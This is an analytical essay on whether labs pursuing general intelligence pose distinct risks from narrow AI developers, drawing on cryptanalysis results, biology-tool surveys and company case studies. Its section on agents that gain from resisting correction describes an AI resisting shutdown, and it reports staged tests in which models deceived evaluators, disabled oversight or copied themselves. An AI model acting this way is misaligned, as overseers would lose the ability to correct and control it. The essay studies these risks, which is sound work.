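# Do labs that aim at general intelligence pose different risks from narrow AI developers?

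## What counts as an AGI lab, and what as a narrow developer?

Most firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) build it for one job, such as driving a car, reading X-rays or predicting how a drug will bind to a protein. A much smaller number of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they are trying to build machines that have the full range of human mental abilities or go well beyond it. People who study AI risk disagree about whether these organisations create dangers that the makers of ordinary AI products do not, partly because the terms are loose.

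A narrow system handles one task or domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do almost nothing else. A general-purpose model is trained broadly enough to handle many unrelated tasks. For example, the language models behind ChatGPT write code, translate letters and discuss medical symptoms. The term applies regardless of what the developer hopes to build next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, a definition close to the wording in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most of those tasks.

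### Why the definition of AGI matters

Other definitions of AGI are in use, and they cover different systems. In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A system that needed a person to direct each step would not qualify, however capable it was. The definition also makes no exception for physical work. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, a research group that tests AI models, leaves physical work out but requires expert-level performance on nearly everything else, including complex projects that last months.

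METR also lists definitions of AGI that measure money instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a profit threshold. One of the less demanding definitions comes from a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, which set out five levels of AGI and placed the ChatGPT of the time in the lowest, "Emerging".

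Much of the confusion comes from treating how general a system is and how good it is as one property. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

An older formal definition, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, combines both properties into one number. In the informal version that Everitt and colleagues give, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The number is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. A chess engine would score very low, and a mediocre generalist may well score higher. But the scale is continuous, and the definition includes no threshold for AGI.

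A company can therefore claim or deny that it has reached AGI without disputing any test result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026) quotes with some scorn in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind was still describing AGI as close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

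In October, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI was two to three years away. He was using a strict definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, as he had argued in a 2023 essay. Two senior people at one company thus date AGI at least five years apart, though both could be right about what the machines can do.

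In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) draw the harsher conclusion that the term refers to no particular technology and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the people who offer them. They cite Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who has said he has no one-sentence definition of AGI. They are right about the incentives, since a company might claim to have reached AGI to win customers, or deny it to avoid an obligation. But a vague goal can still determine whom an organisation hires and what it spends money on, and the organisation's public statements of that goal are on record even when nobody can agree on whether it has been reached.

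An AGI lab is therefore an organisation, or a unit of one, that publicly states the aim of building AGI or superintelligence, whether or not it has achieved it. A narrow developer is a firm that builds AI for one task or domain.

### Aim, capability and corporate position

The usual contrast between AGI labs and narrow developers treats three variables as one, though real organisations combine them in different ways. The first is the organisation's stated aim. The second is capability, meaning what its systems can do and across how many domains. The third is corporate position, meaning whether the organisation is independent and answers to its own board and investors, or is a unit of a larger corporation that controls its budget.

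| Organisation | Stated aim | What it builds | Corporate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | General-purpose models at the most capable level | Independent, with large outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | General-purpose models at the most capable level | Unit of Google, whose parent is Alphabet |
| IBM | Tools for business | General-purpose language models (the Granite family) | Public company with its own research arm |
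| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery | Models of proteins and drug molecules | Offshoot of DeepMind, with outside investors |
| Harvey | Software for lawyers | A product on top of models that other firms trained | Independent start-up |

Anthropic, like OpenAI, counts as an AGI lab. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", but the system he describes would outdo Nobel prizewinners in most fields, which is AGI at the least. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named after its aim. Microsoft's superintelligence team, announced in 2025, is part of a larger corporation, as is Google DeepMind, which is clearly subordinate to its parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) records that DeepMind's staff heard about changes to their organisation in August 2026 from Sundar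 Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet.

Isomorphic Labs is a useful example of a narrow developer because it shares so much with an AGI lab. DeepMind spun it out in 2021 to develop medicines using AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis runs both companies. A system's narrow range is a poor guide to its power or budget. 澎湃新闻 reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and that by the company's own account its drug-design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest pairings of proteins and drug-like molecules.

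Harvey complicates the distinction in a different way because it is a deployer, a firm that builds a product on a model someone else trained. Lawyers use the product as a legal tool, but the underlying model can do many other things. When OpenAI offers a new model to outside developers, every firm that builds on it gains general-purpose capability within days, without changing its own goals. A count of narrow products would therefore overstate how much of the industry runs on narrow systems.

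### Two attempts to count the AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every organisation working towards AGI. Its first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), lists 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects were not active on safety. Baum found them through eleven technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and extensive web searches.

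*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The number had barely grown since 2017, for which the wider search retrospectively found 70 projects.

The 2020 survey sorted the projects by what they had published about AGI safety. Eighteen had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The researchers found too little information to judge the remaining 38. Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret this as a sign of widespread neglect, though they grant that some projects may have worked on safety in private. They also single out academic projects as inattentive, but their counts support this only modestly. Of the 42 purely corporate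 projects, 19 at least acknowledged the problem, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

These figures can't show whether narrow developers, such as makers of driving software or medical scanners, did more or less about the safety of their systems, because both surveys covered only AGI projects. Inclusion also depended on a project's stated aim. The 2020 survey left out projects in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many others to review individually.

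Google Brain therefore appears in the survey as a group focused on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The list of 72 included hobby projects that took up less than one person's working week. Four projects counted as large. Two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, are still leading AI labs; the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were Swiss-based efforts to simulate brains. Because the list was based on stated aims, it included two of the most important organisations but missed much of the work that made their later systems possible.

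By late 2026 the group looks very different. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, the same year Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence did not exist when the second survey came out, and METR counts xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues carefully searched seven large technology companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found no AGI project at any of them. Amazon has since set up an organisation with AGI in its name, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's foremost goal.

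The scale has also changed. The survey's top size category began at about 50 full-time staff. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation.

AGI research has also become more commercial. The 2020 survey looked for evidence that long-term AGI research was paying for itself in the short term, and found only hints. OpenAI now sells ordinary subscribers a model that its president thinks may be AGI. An AGI lab in 2026 is usually a product company too, so dividing the industry into researchers pursuing AGI and firms with customers no longer works.

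### A test for distinct risks

A risk is distinct if it would be absent, or much smaller, without the factor being tested, whether that is the lab's aim, its capability or its corporate position. This test is better than listing the harms that AGI labs might cause, because a narrow developer might cause the same harms.

Suppose a general-purpose model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. If IBM had released a model with the same skills on the same terms, the break-in would have been just as likely. The risk in this case comes from the model's capability, and the aim of building AGI adds nothing to it. The aim does add risk if a lab cuts its safety testing short to reach AGI before a rival, when a company with an identical model and no such aim would have finished the tests. Comparing OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have similar aims and systems but different owners, can help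 show the effect of corporate position.

The aim is the hardest of the three to isolate. Nearly all the companies with the most capable models say they want AGI or something beyond it, so there is hardly any developer at that level without the aim to compare them with. The aim may also be part of the reason the capability exists, if investors fund enormous training runs because they have been promised AGI. In that case, removing the aim would remove the capability too, and the same risk would be counted under both. We can avoid this by holding capability fixed and asking what risk the aim still adds, then asking separately how much sooner the capability arrived because somebody was aiming at it.

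## What dangers come from building a general system?

Some dangers come with a general system no matter who builds it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives a useful account of what these dangers have in common. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and his essay openly argues against building AGI.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

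Aguirre reads the letters A, G and I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the capacity to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His "full" AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a much higher standard than matching people at most tasks. His examples show that plenty of software has one or two of these properties.

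| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

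When a system lacks one of the three properties, people have some protection. A narrow system can fail only within its domain, and a passive one does nothing until somebody acts on its answer. If a system is weak, people can usually spot its mistakes and undo them. A system with all three properties removes all of these protections. It can also replace a whole worker rather than only help one, which Aguirre thinks is the main reason companies want it.

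Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one of these properties tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. For example, a developer can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in software that lets it act. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, so he doesn't think serious harm requires the combination.

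When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two. Models struggled with long tasks, and even an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). By the summer of 2026, a Claude model was working for days on open problems in cryptography with only occasional human direction.

### Abilities that spread to dangerous fields

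The developer of a narrow model chooses what it will do well by picking a task, defining a score for it and training the model to raise that score. A general model learns to predict text that people produced while doing thousands of different things, and predicting that text accurately taksome of the skills that went into it. Many of those skills, such as algebra, programming and searching the literature, are used in many fields. When the developer improves them, the model gets better in every field that depends on them, including dangerous ones that the developer never considered.

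An example is the attack on HAWK that Anthropic reported in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. An international team designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had survived two years of expert review.

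HAWK's security rests on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, found such a symmetry.

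The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The research took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The person running it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised the model on project management, such as how to keep track of its ideas.

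Anthropic doesn't say whether it had trained the model in code-breaking, so the HAWK attack doesn't prove that the model gained an ability in a field where it had no training. But the company links the result to the general mathematical ability behind other recent proofs by language models, and says that a year earlier such models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. The model's code-breaking ability therefore most likely came, at least partly, from its general mathematical ability.

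A narrow code-breaking program could do just as much damage, but someone would have to decide to build it, hire people who understood lattices and pay for the work. Isomorphic's drug-design software will not start finding flaws in signature schemes as it gets better at chemistry.

### Uses that no test plan covers

Aguirre distinguishes three ways software can be unpredictable: in its scope, its behaviour and its results. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. A general model can be unpredictable in all three ways. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and the model had abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw.

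A general system is harder to test than a narrow one. A driverless-taxi company can write down its cars' operating domain, meaning the streets, speeds and weather in which they may drive, and can have a car pull over when it leaves that domain. The list is never complete because, as Aguirre points out, safe driving takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. But the company knows what job it is testing and what a crash looks like. The developer of a general model can't list every job people will give the model, so it can't list every way the model could fail.

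It is also hard to show that a general model lacks an ability. In the same project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In its first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then wrote that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude reorganised the search around new ideas, and after a few more prompts and several days it produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks.

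The attack has no practical use, since it works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires an attacker to obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. But an evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model couldn't do this kind of research. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave up too early or asked in the wrong way.

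### Agents that gain from resisting correction

Suppose an agent values achieving its goal at V, its operators will shut it down with probability p before it finishes, and preventing the shutdown would mean giving up something it values at c. If prevention always works, the agent gains by resisting whenever pV is greater than c. This condition is the same for any goal, including a harmless one. Aguirre lists other things that would help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power and influence over what people believe. He compares such agents to corporations, which seek political power because it helps them make a profit.

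A chess engine also has a goal, but it can represent only a chessboard. Its moves can't affect its power switch, and nothing in its program describes one. A general agent may have information about its operators and how they shut systems down. If it is also autonomous, it can act on that information, and if it is capable enough, its plan may work. The combination of generality, autonomy and capability matters most here, because an agent that lacked any one of them would have trouble resisting shutdown.

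A general agent gets new goals from every user, which makes the problem worse because nobody can examine each goal for an incentive to avoid interruption. The maker of a narrow product can study one objective for years and look for ways it might go wrong.

The argument makes the disputable assumption that a trained model will behave as if it were maximising something. Today's assistants take most of their goals from users, one task at a time. Aguirre supports the assumption with tests in which models deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere. Researchers staged those situations, although incidents with unreleased agents have since occurred outside such tests. One of his examples is much weaker. He counts ChatGPT's refusal to help mix a poison as an early, arguably benign loss of control, but OpenAI trained the model to refuse, so only the user lost control.

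Aguirre accepts that a perfectly obedient AGI is conceivable, but he claims that nobody knows how to build one, or how to make a system care about what people want rather than just act as if it does.

### Systems that replace the people who check them

Human oversight becomes difficult when a machine produces work faster than people can review it. In Anthropic's cryptography project, Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Neither was a cryptographer, so they spent part of that time learning the subject. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

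Where no such quick check exists, companies will be tempted to let another model do the reviewing, because insisting on human review would make them slower than rivals that don't. But if the reviewing model tends to miss the same errors as the first, its approval adds little safety. Control can also pass to an AI system without anyone seizing it. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI system gives good advice so consistently that the executive ends up doing little more than approving it.

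Narrow systems cause a milder form of the problem. A radiologist may come to trust an image reader too much and stop looking carefully, but the image reader can't also replace the hospital's auditor, the regulator or the manager who would withdraw it from use. Similarly, AlphaFold can't take over the laboratory measurements used to check its predictions. A general model can take over work at each of these levels. Some AI companies even plan to have each generation of models help align the next (that is, make it reliably do what people want). Aguirre objects that this plan assumes the trustworthiness it is supposed to produce.

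### Alternatives to one general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed one alternative, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A large collection of services would each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of one agent doing everything. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI research could speed up without any single system rewriting itself. People would decide what to ask for and how to combine the results.

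In a modular design, somebody has to divide each project into tasks and pass information between the parts, so a single agent that can see the whole project will often be quicker. Aguirre likes modular designs but expects them to take more engineering effort than one enormous network. He wants legal caps on computing power partly to offset that disadvantage.

The industry has also moved in a different direction since 2019. The system that broke HAWK divided the work among several copies of the same general model. The copies exchanged messages, and one pursued an idea that another had rejected too soon. Dividing the work does little to limit what a system can do if every part has the full range of abilities.

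Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues propose a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be general and highly capable but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Without a goal to protect, the system should have no reason to resist being switched off.

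The tradeoff is that a Scientist AI couldn't act. It could estimate which drug is likely to work but couldn't run the company that makes it. An accurate answer about a dangerous virus would still be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it, so the proposal does much less about abilities that spread to harmful fields. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. This could make agents safer, but it still involves building them.

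A third group argues that specialised systems perform better. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, deny that even humans are general. They say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess by a computer's standards. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and on the simpler point that a system with fixed resources does better at one task if it doesn't have to learn others.

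AlphaFold is good evidence for them. By Aguirre's figures, it used about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The theorem is weaker evidence because it covers all possible problems, while the ones people care about have a lot in common. For example, skill in mathematics helps with cryptography, as the HAWK attack suggests.

Aguirre warns that systems built to be narrow from the start can fail in unusual cases because they have so little knowledge outside their field. As a compromise, he suggests that developers spend about half of a model's training budget on general knowledge and the rest on one field.

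The proposal from Goldfeder and colleagues also does little for safety. They want systems that can learn to beat humans at anything important. Narrowness offers protection because it keeps a system within a fixed domain. A system that could learn anything important would have no such domain, and its developer couldn't list its uses in advance any better than OpenAI could for GPT-4.

Aguirre favours what he calls Tool AI, systems that avoid the dangerous combination or come with strong guarantees of human control. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive and considers that a real drawback, but he thinks the slower progress is worth accepting.

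### The case that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that making a machine more capable does not automatically make it more powerful. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change slowly, and they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

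Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues more simply that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. It adds that firms, regulators and users can intervene at many steps between development and deployment, and that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so improving its design can't remove them. They also think that controlling AI systems doesn't require solving alignment first and isn't especially hard.

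The HAWK attack fits this picture quite well, because the government competition existed to find flaws before anyone relied on the schemes, and no software in use had to change. But slow adoption is poor protection against misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it gains much from a new model, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers only needs access to the model.

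Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Aguirre that general systems can have uses nobody anticipated. They write that AI companions and some of the harms of overly flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. They infer that society should become better at absorbing shocks, while Aguirre infers that nobody should build the most general systems.

They are also right that professionals are slow to hand over their judgement to AI. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. However, those figures predate today's agents and come from a profession with licences and malpractice suits. An AI company that lets a model review its own research faces far fewer outside checks.

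Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the 2025 guide, they said they had barely discussed it because they thought outside bottlenecks would remain, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect very rapid change, reports that those forecasters think progress will accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research.

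By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They now treat alignment as one defence among several.

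Some evidence still supports them. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in ability between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their first trials. HAWK is consistent with that gap, since it is easy to check whether a program has recovered the key. But the gap offers little reassurance about oversight, because open-ended work is where people have the most trouble telling good results from bad ones.

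Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the framework's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. He argues that humans were under no evolutionary pressure to reach the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and isn't fixed by biology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay's claims are correct.

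The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. That is too simple even for jobs, because laws and customs can keep people in posts that a machine could fill. But it raises a safety problem that Narayanan and Kapoor need to answer. External limits are a convincing safeguard for a driving system that can't edit its own permissions, but a general model may write a company's access controls, its monitoring software and the reports its auditors read. The company then has to keep that work away from the model it is trying to restrain, even when using the model is the cheapest and fastest way to do it.

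## How much harm can narrow systems do?

Restricting a system to one domain limits where it can fail, but not how much harm it can do there. Narrow products in drug design, companionship and driving show some of the harm that is possible, and their developers had sometimes done little to prevent it.

### Drug-discovery and biology software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, was invited to tell a Swiss arms control conference how such software could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took one of their programs, which normally steers away from toxic molecules, and had it look for them instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000, including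 a known nerve agent and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the program only predicted they were toxic and that no one has tested the predictions. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce the chemical and survive doing so. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much closer the software would bring a criminal to an attack. But it does show that people can switch a narrow program from a good purpose to a terrible one without giving it any new ability, because software that helps chemists avoid poisons has to be able to recognise them.

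In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of similar risks in biology. They found 1,131 AI tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They looked at what each tool could do for someone with bad intentions, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* counts 13 tools as "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up.

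The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that eight of the 13 tools in the top group (61.5%) were fully open source. The developers of those eight can't take them back. A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone could make a pathogen with it.

Few of these tools have any protection against misuse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, checked 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 for documented safeguards, such as filters on harmful outputs, limits on access or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. It found them in 3.2% of the models (*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*). The models included the leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the rest, the figure was 1.4%, or about 17 models. An earlier count of some 360 models, in Villalobos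 and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, had found safeguards in fewer than 3%, so the share has hardly changed.

The 1.4% figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because a model that predicts how well a pill dissolves doesn't need a biosecurity filter, and the database probably contains many such models. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI understandably withholds the details for individual models. It also didn't test whether the safeguards work. Still, only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, so for nearly all the rest, outsiders have no evidence that anyone checked whether the model was dangerous.

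Part of the gap has a technical cause. A chatbot can often tell what a person wants, which allows it to refuse a request. Biological models can't recognize intent or refuse anything, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Money and staff probably matter too. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, and Epoch AI estimates that even the largest biology training runs are about a hundredth the size of those for frontier models. A university group working at that scale is unlikely to employ a safety team.

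### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its app lets people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The founders returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

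In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, she alleged that Character.AI had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and didn't respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports her lawyers' argument that the company had few ways, if any, to protect him or alert an adult. Other families then brought similar suits.

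Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five of the cases in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the harm. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Character.AI added pop-ups pointing to mental health services and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots only after the lawsuits had begun. That ban came in autumn 2025, about four years after the company was founded.

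Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The bankruptcy created a new danger for users because their conversations were among the assets to be sold. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the planned sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors, and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

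The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI's chats, saying the company had promised users not to sell their data. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and the proposed contract put no privacy limits on its use of the chats.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and a court hearing is still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale now excludes minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026), but not adults' chats.

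Character.AI had about 70 employees in 2025, so a company much smaller than OpenAI can hold the secrets of millions of people. It is not a perfect example of a narrow developer, though. Its product was companionship and entertainment, but its founders also talked about "personalized superintelligence", and its bots ran on language models that could discuss almost anything. OpenAI faces lawsuits too, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to young people's suicides. The common factor is that vulnerable people confide in both products, whatever each company hopes to build later.

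### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from traffic, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at roughly 60 miles per hour at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

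In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash and told it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot had been on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot was meant for controlled-access highways, and the car reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. But the software let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla had not done so.

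The US road-safety regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. By the time the regulator closed its long investigation in April 2024, Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers.

The maker of a narrow product can define where it is safe to use, but may not enforce those limits. Tesla set such limits for Autopilot but left drivers to enforce them. Road accidents are at least visible and reported to police, so regulators can count them, and a carmaker can change its software afterwards. Regulators can't count harms from a biological design tool in the same way, and its developer can't change the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

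### Which catastrophes need a general system?

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that debates about AGI distract people from closer threats. An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, even if it can't write poetry. AI has achieved superhuman results in some fields and poor ones in others, so the first society-scale disasters should come from a system that is superb in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

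The argument is sound up to a point, but it conflates the claim that AI can be dangerous before it amounts to AGI with the claim that narrow AI can be dangerous. Two of the examples, the decline in translators' work and the extreme flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o, concern general-purpose language abilities, so they support only the first claim. The biological example supports both.

Even in biology, a model's generality affects who can do harm. A narrow design tool helps with one step of a long project, and its user has to know what to ask it and what to do with the answer. It therefore mainly helps people who are already experts, and may increase the worst harm they can do. A general model that can explain the field, plan the work and operate the tool could give many more people the ability to do harm. A society could reasonably fear either kind of system more, depending on whether it thinks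 skill or malice is rarer.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has considered which dangers would remain if advanced AI never became an agent with general abilities. He calls the exercise very speculative. His main worries are lasting dictatorship, war between great powers and deliberate misuse. He also includes the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer.

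The case that narrow systems could lead to war is fairly strong. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. A system that only tracked submarines, and had no goals of its own, could weaken that ability, and a government that feared losing its submarines might fire first.

How much narrow systems could contribute to dictatorship is less clear. Ngo argues that a ruler normally needs many people to keep control, and that the more of this work AI does, the smaller the ruling group can be. Narrow systems can recognise faces, censor messages and pick out dissidents. But a ruler also needs people to run the ministries and command the police, and they can refuse orders or change sides. Replacing nearly all of them would take AI that can do nearly all of their jobs, which is close to the definition of AGI. Narrow AI could make a dictatorship harsher and more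 durable, but a permanent one run by a handful of people probably requires general systems.
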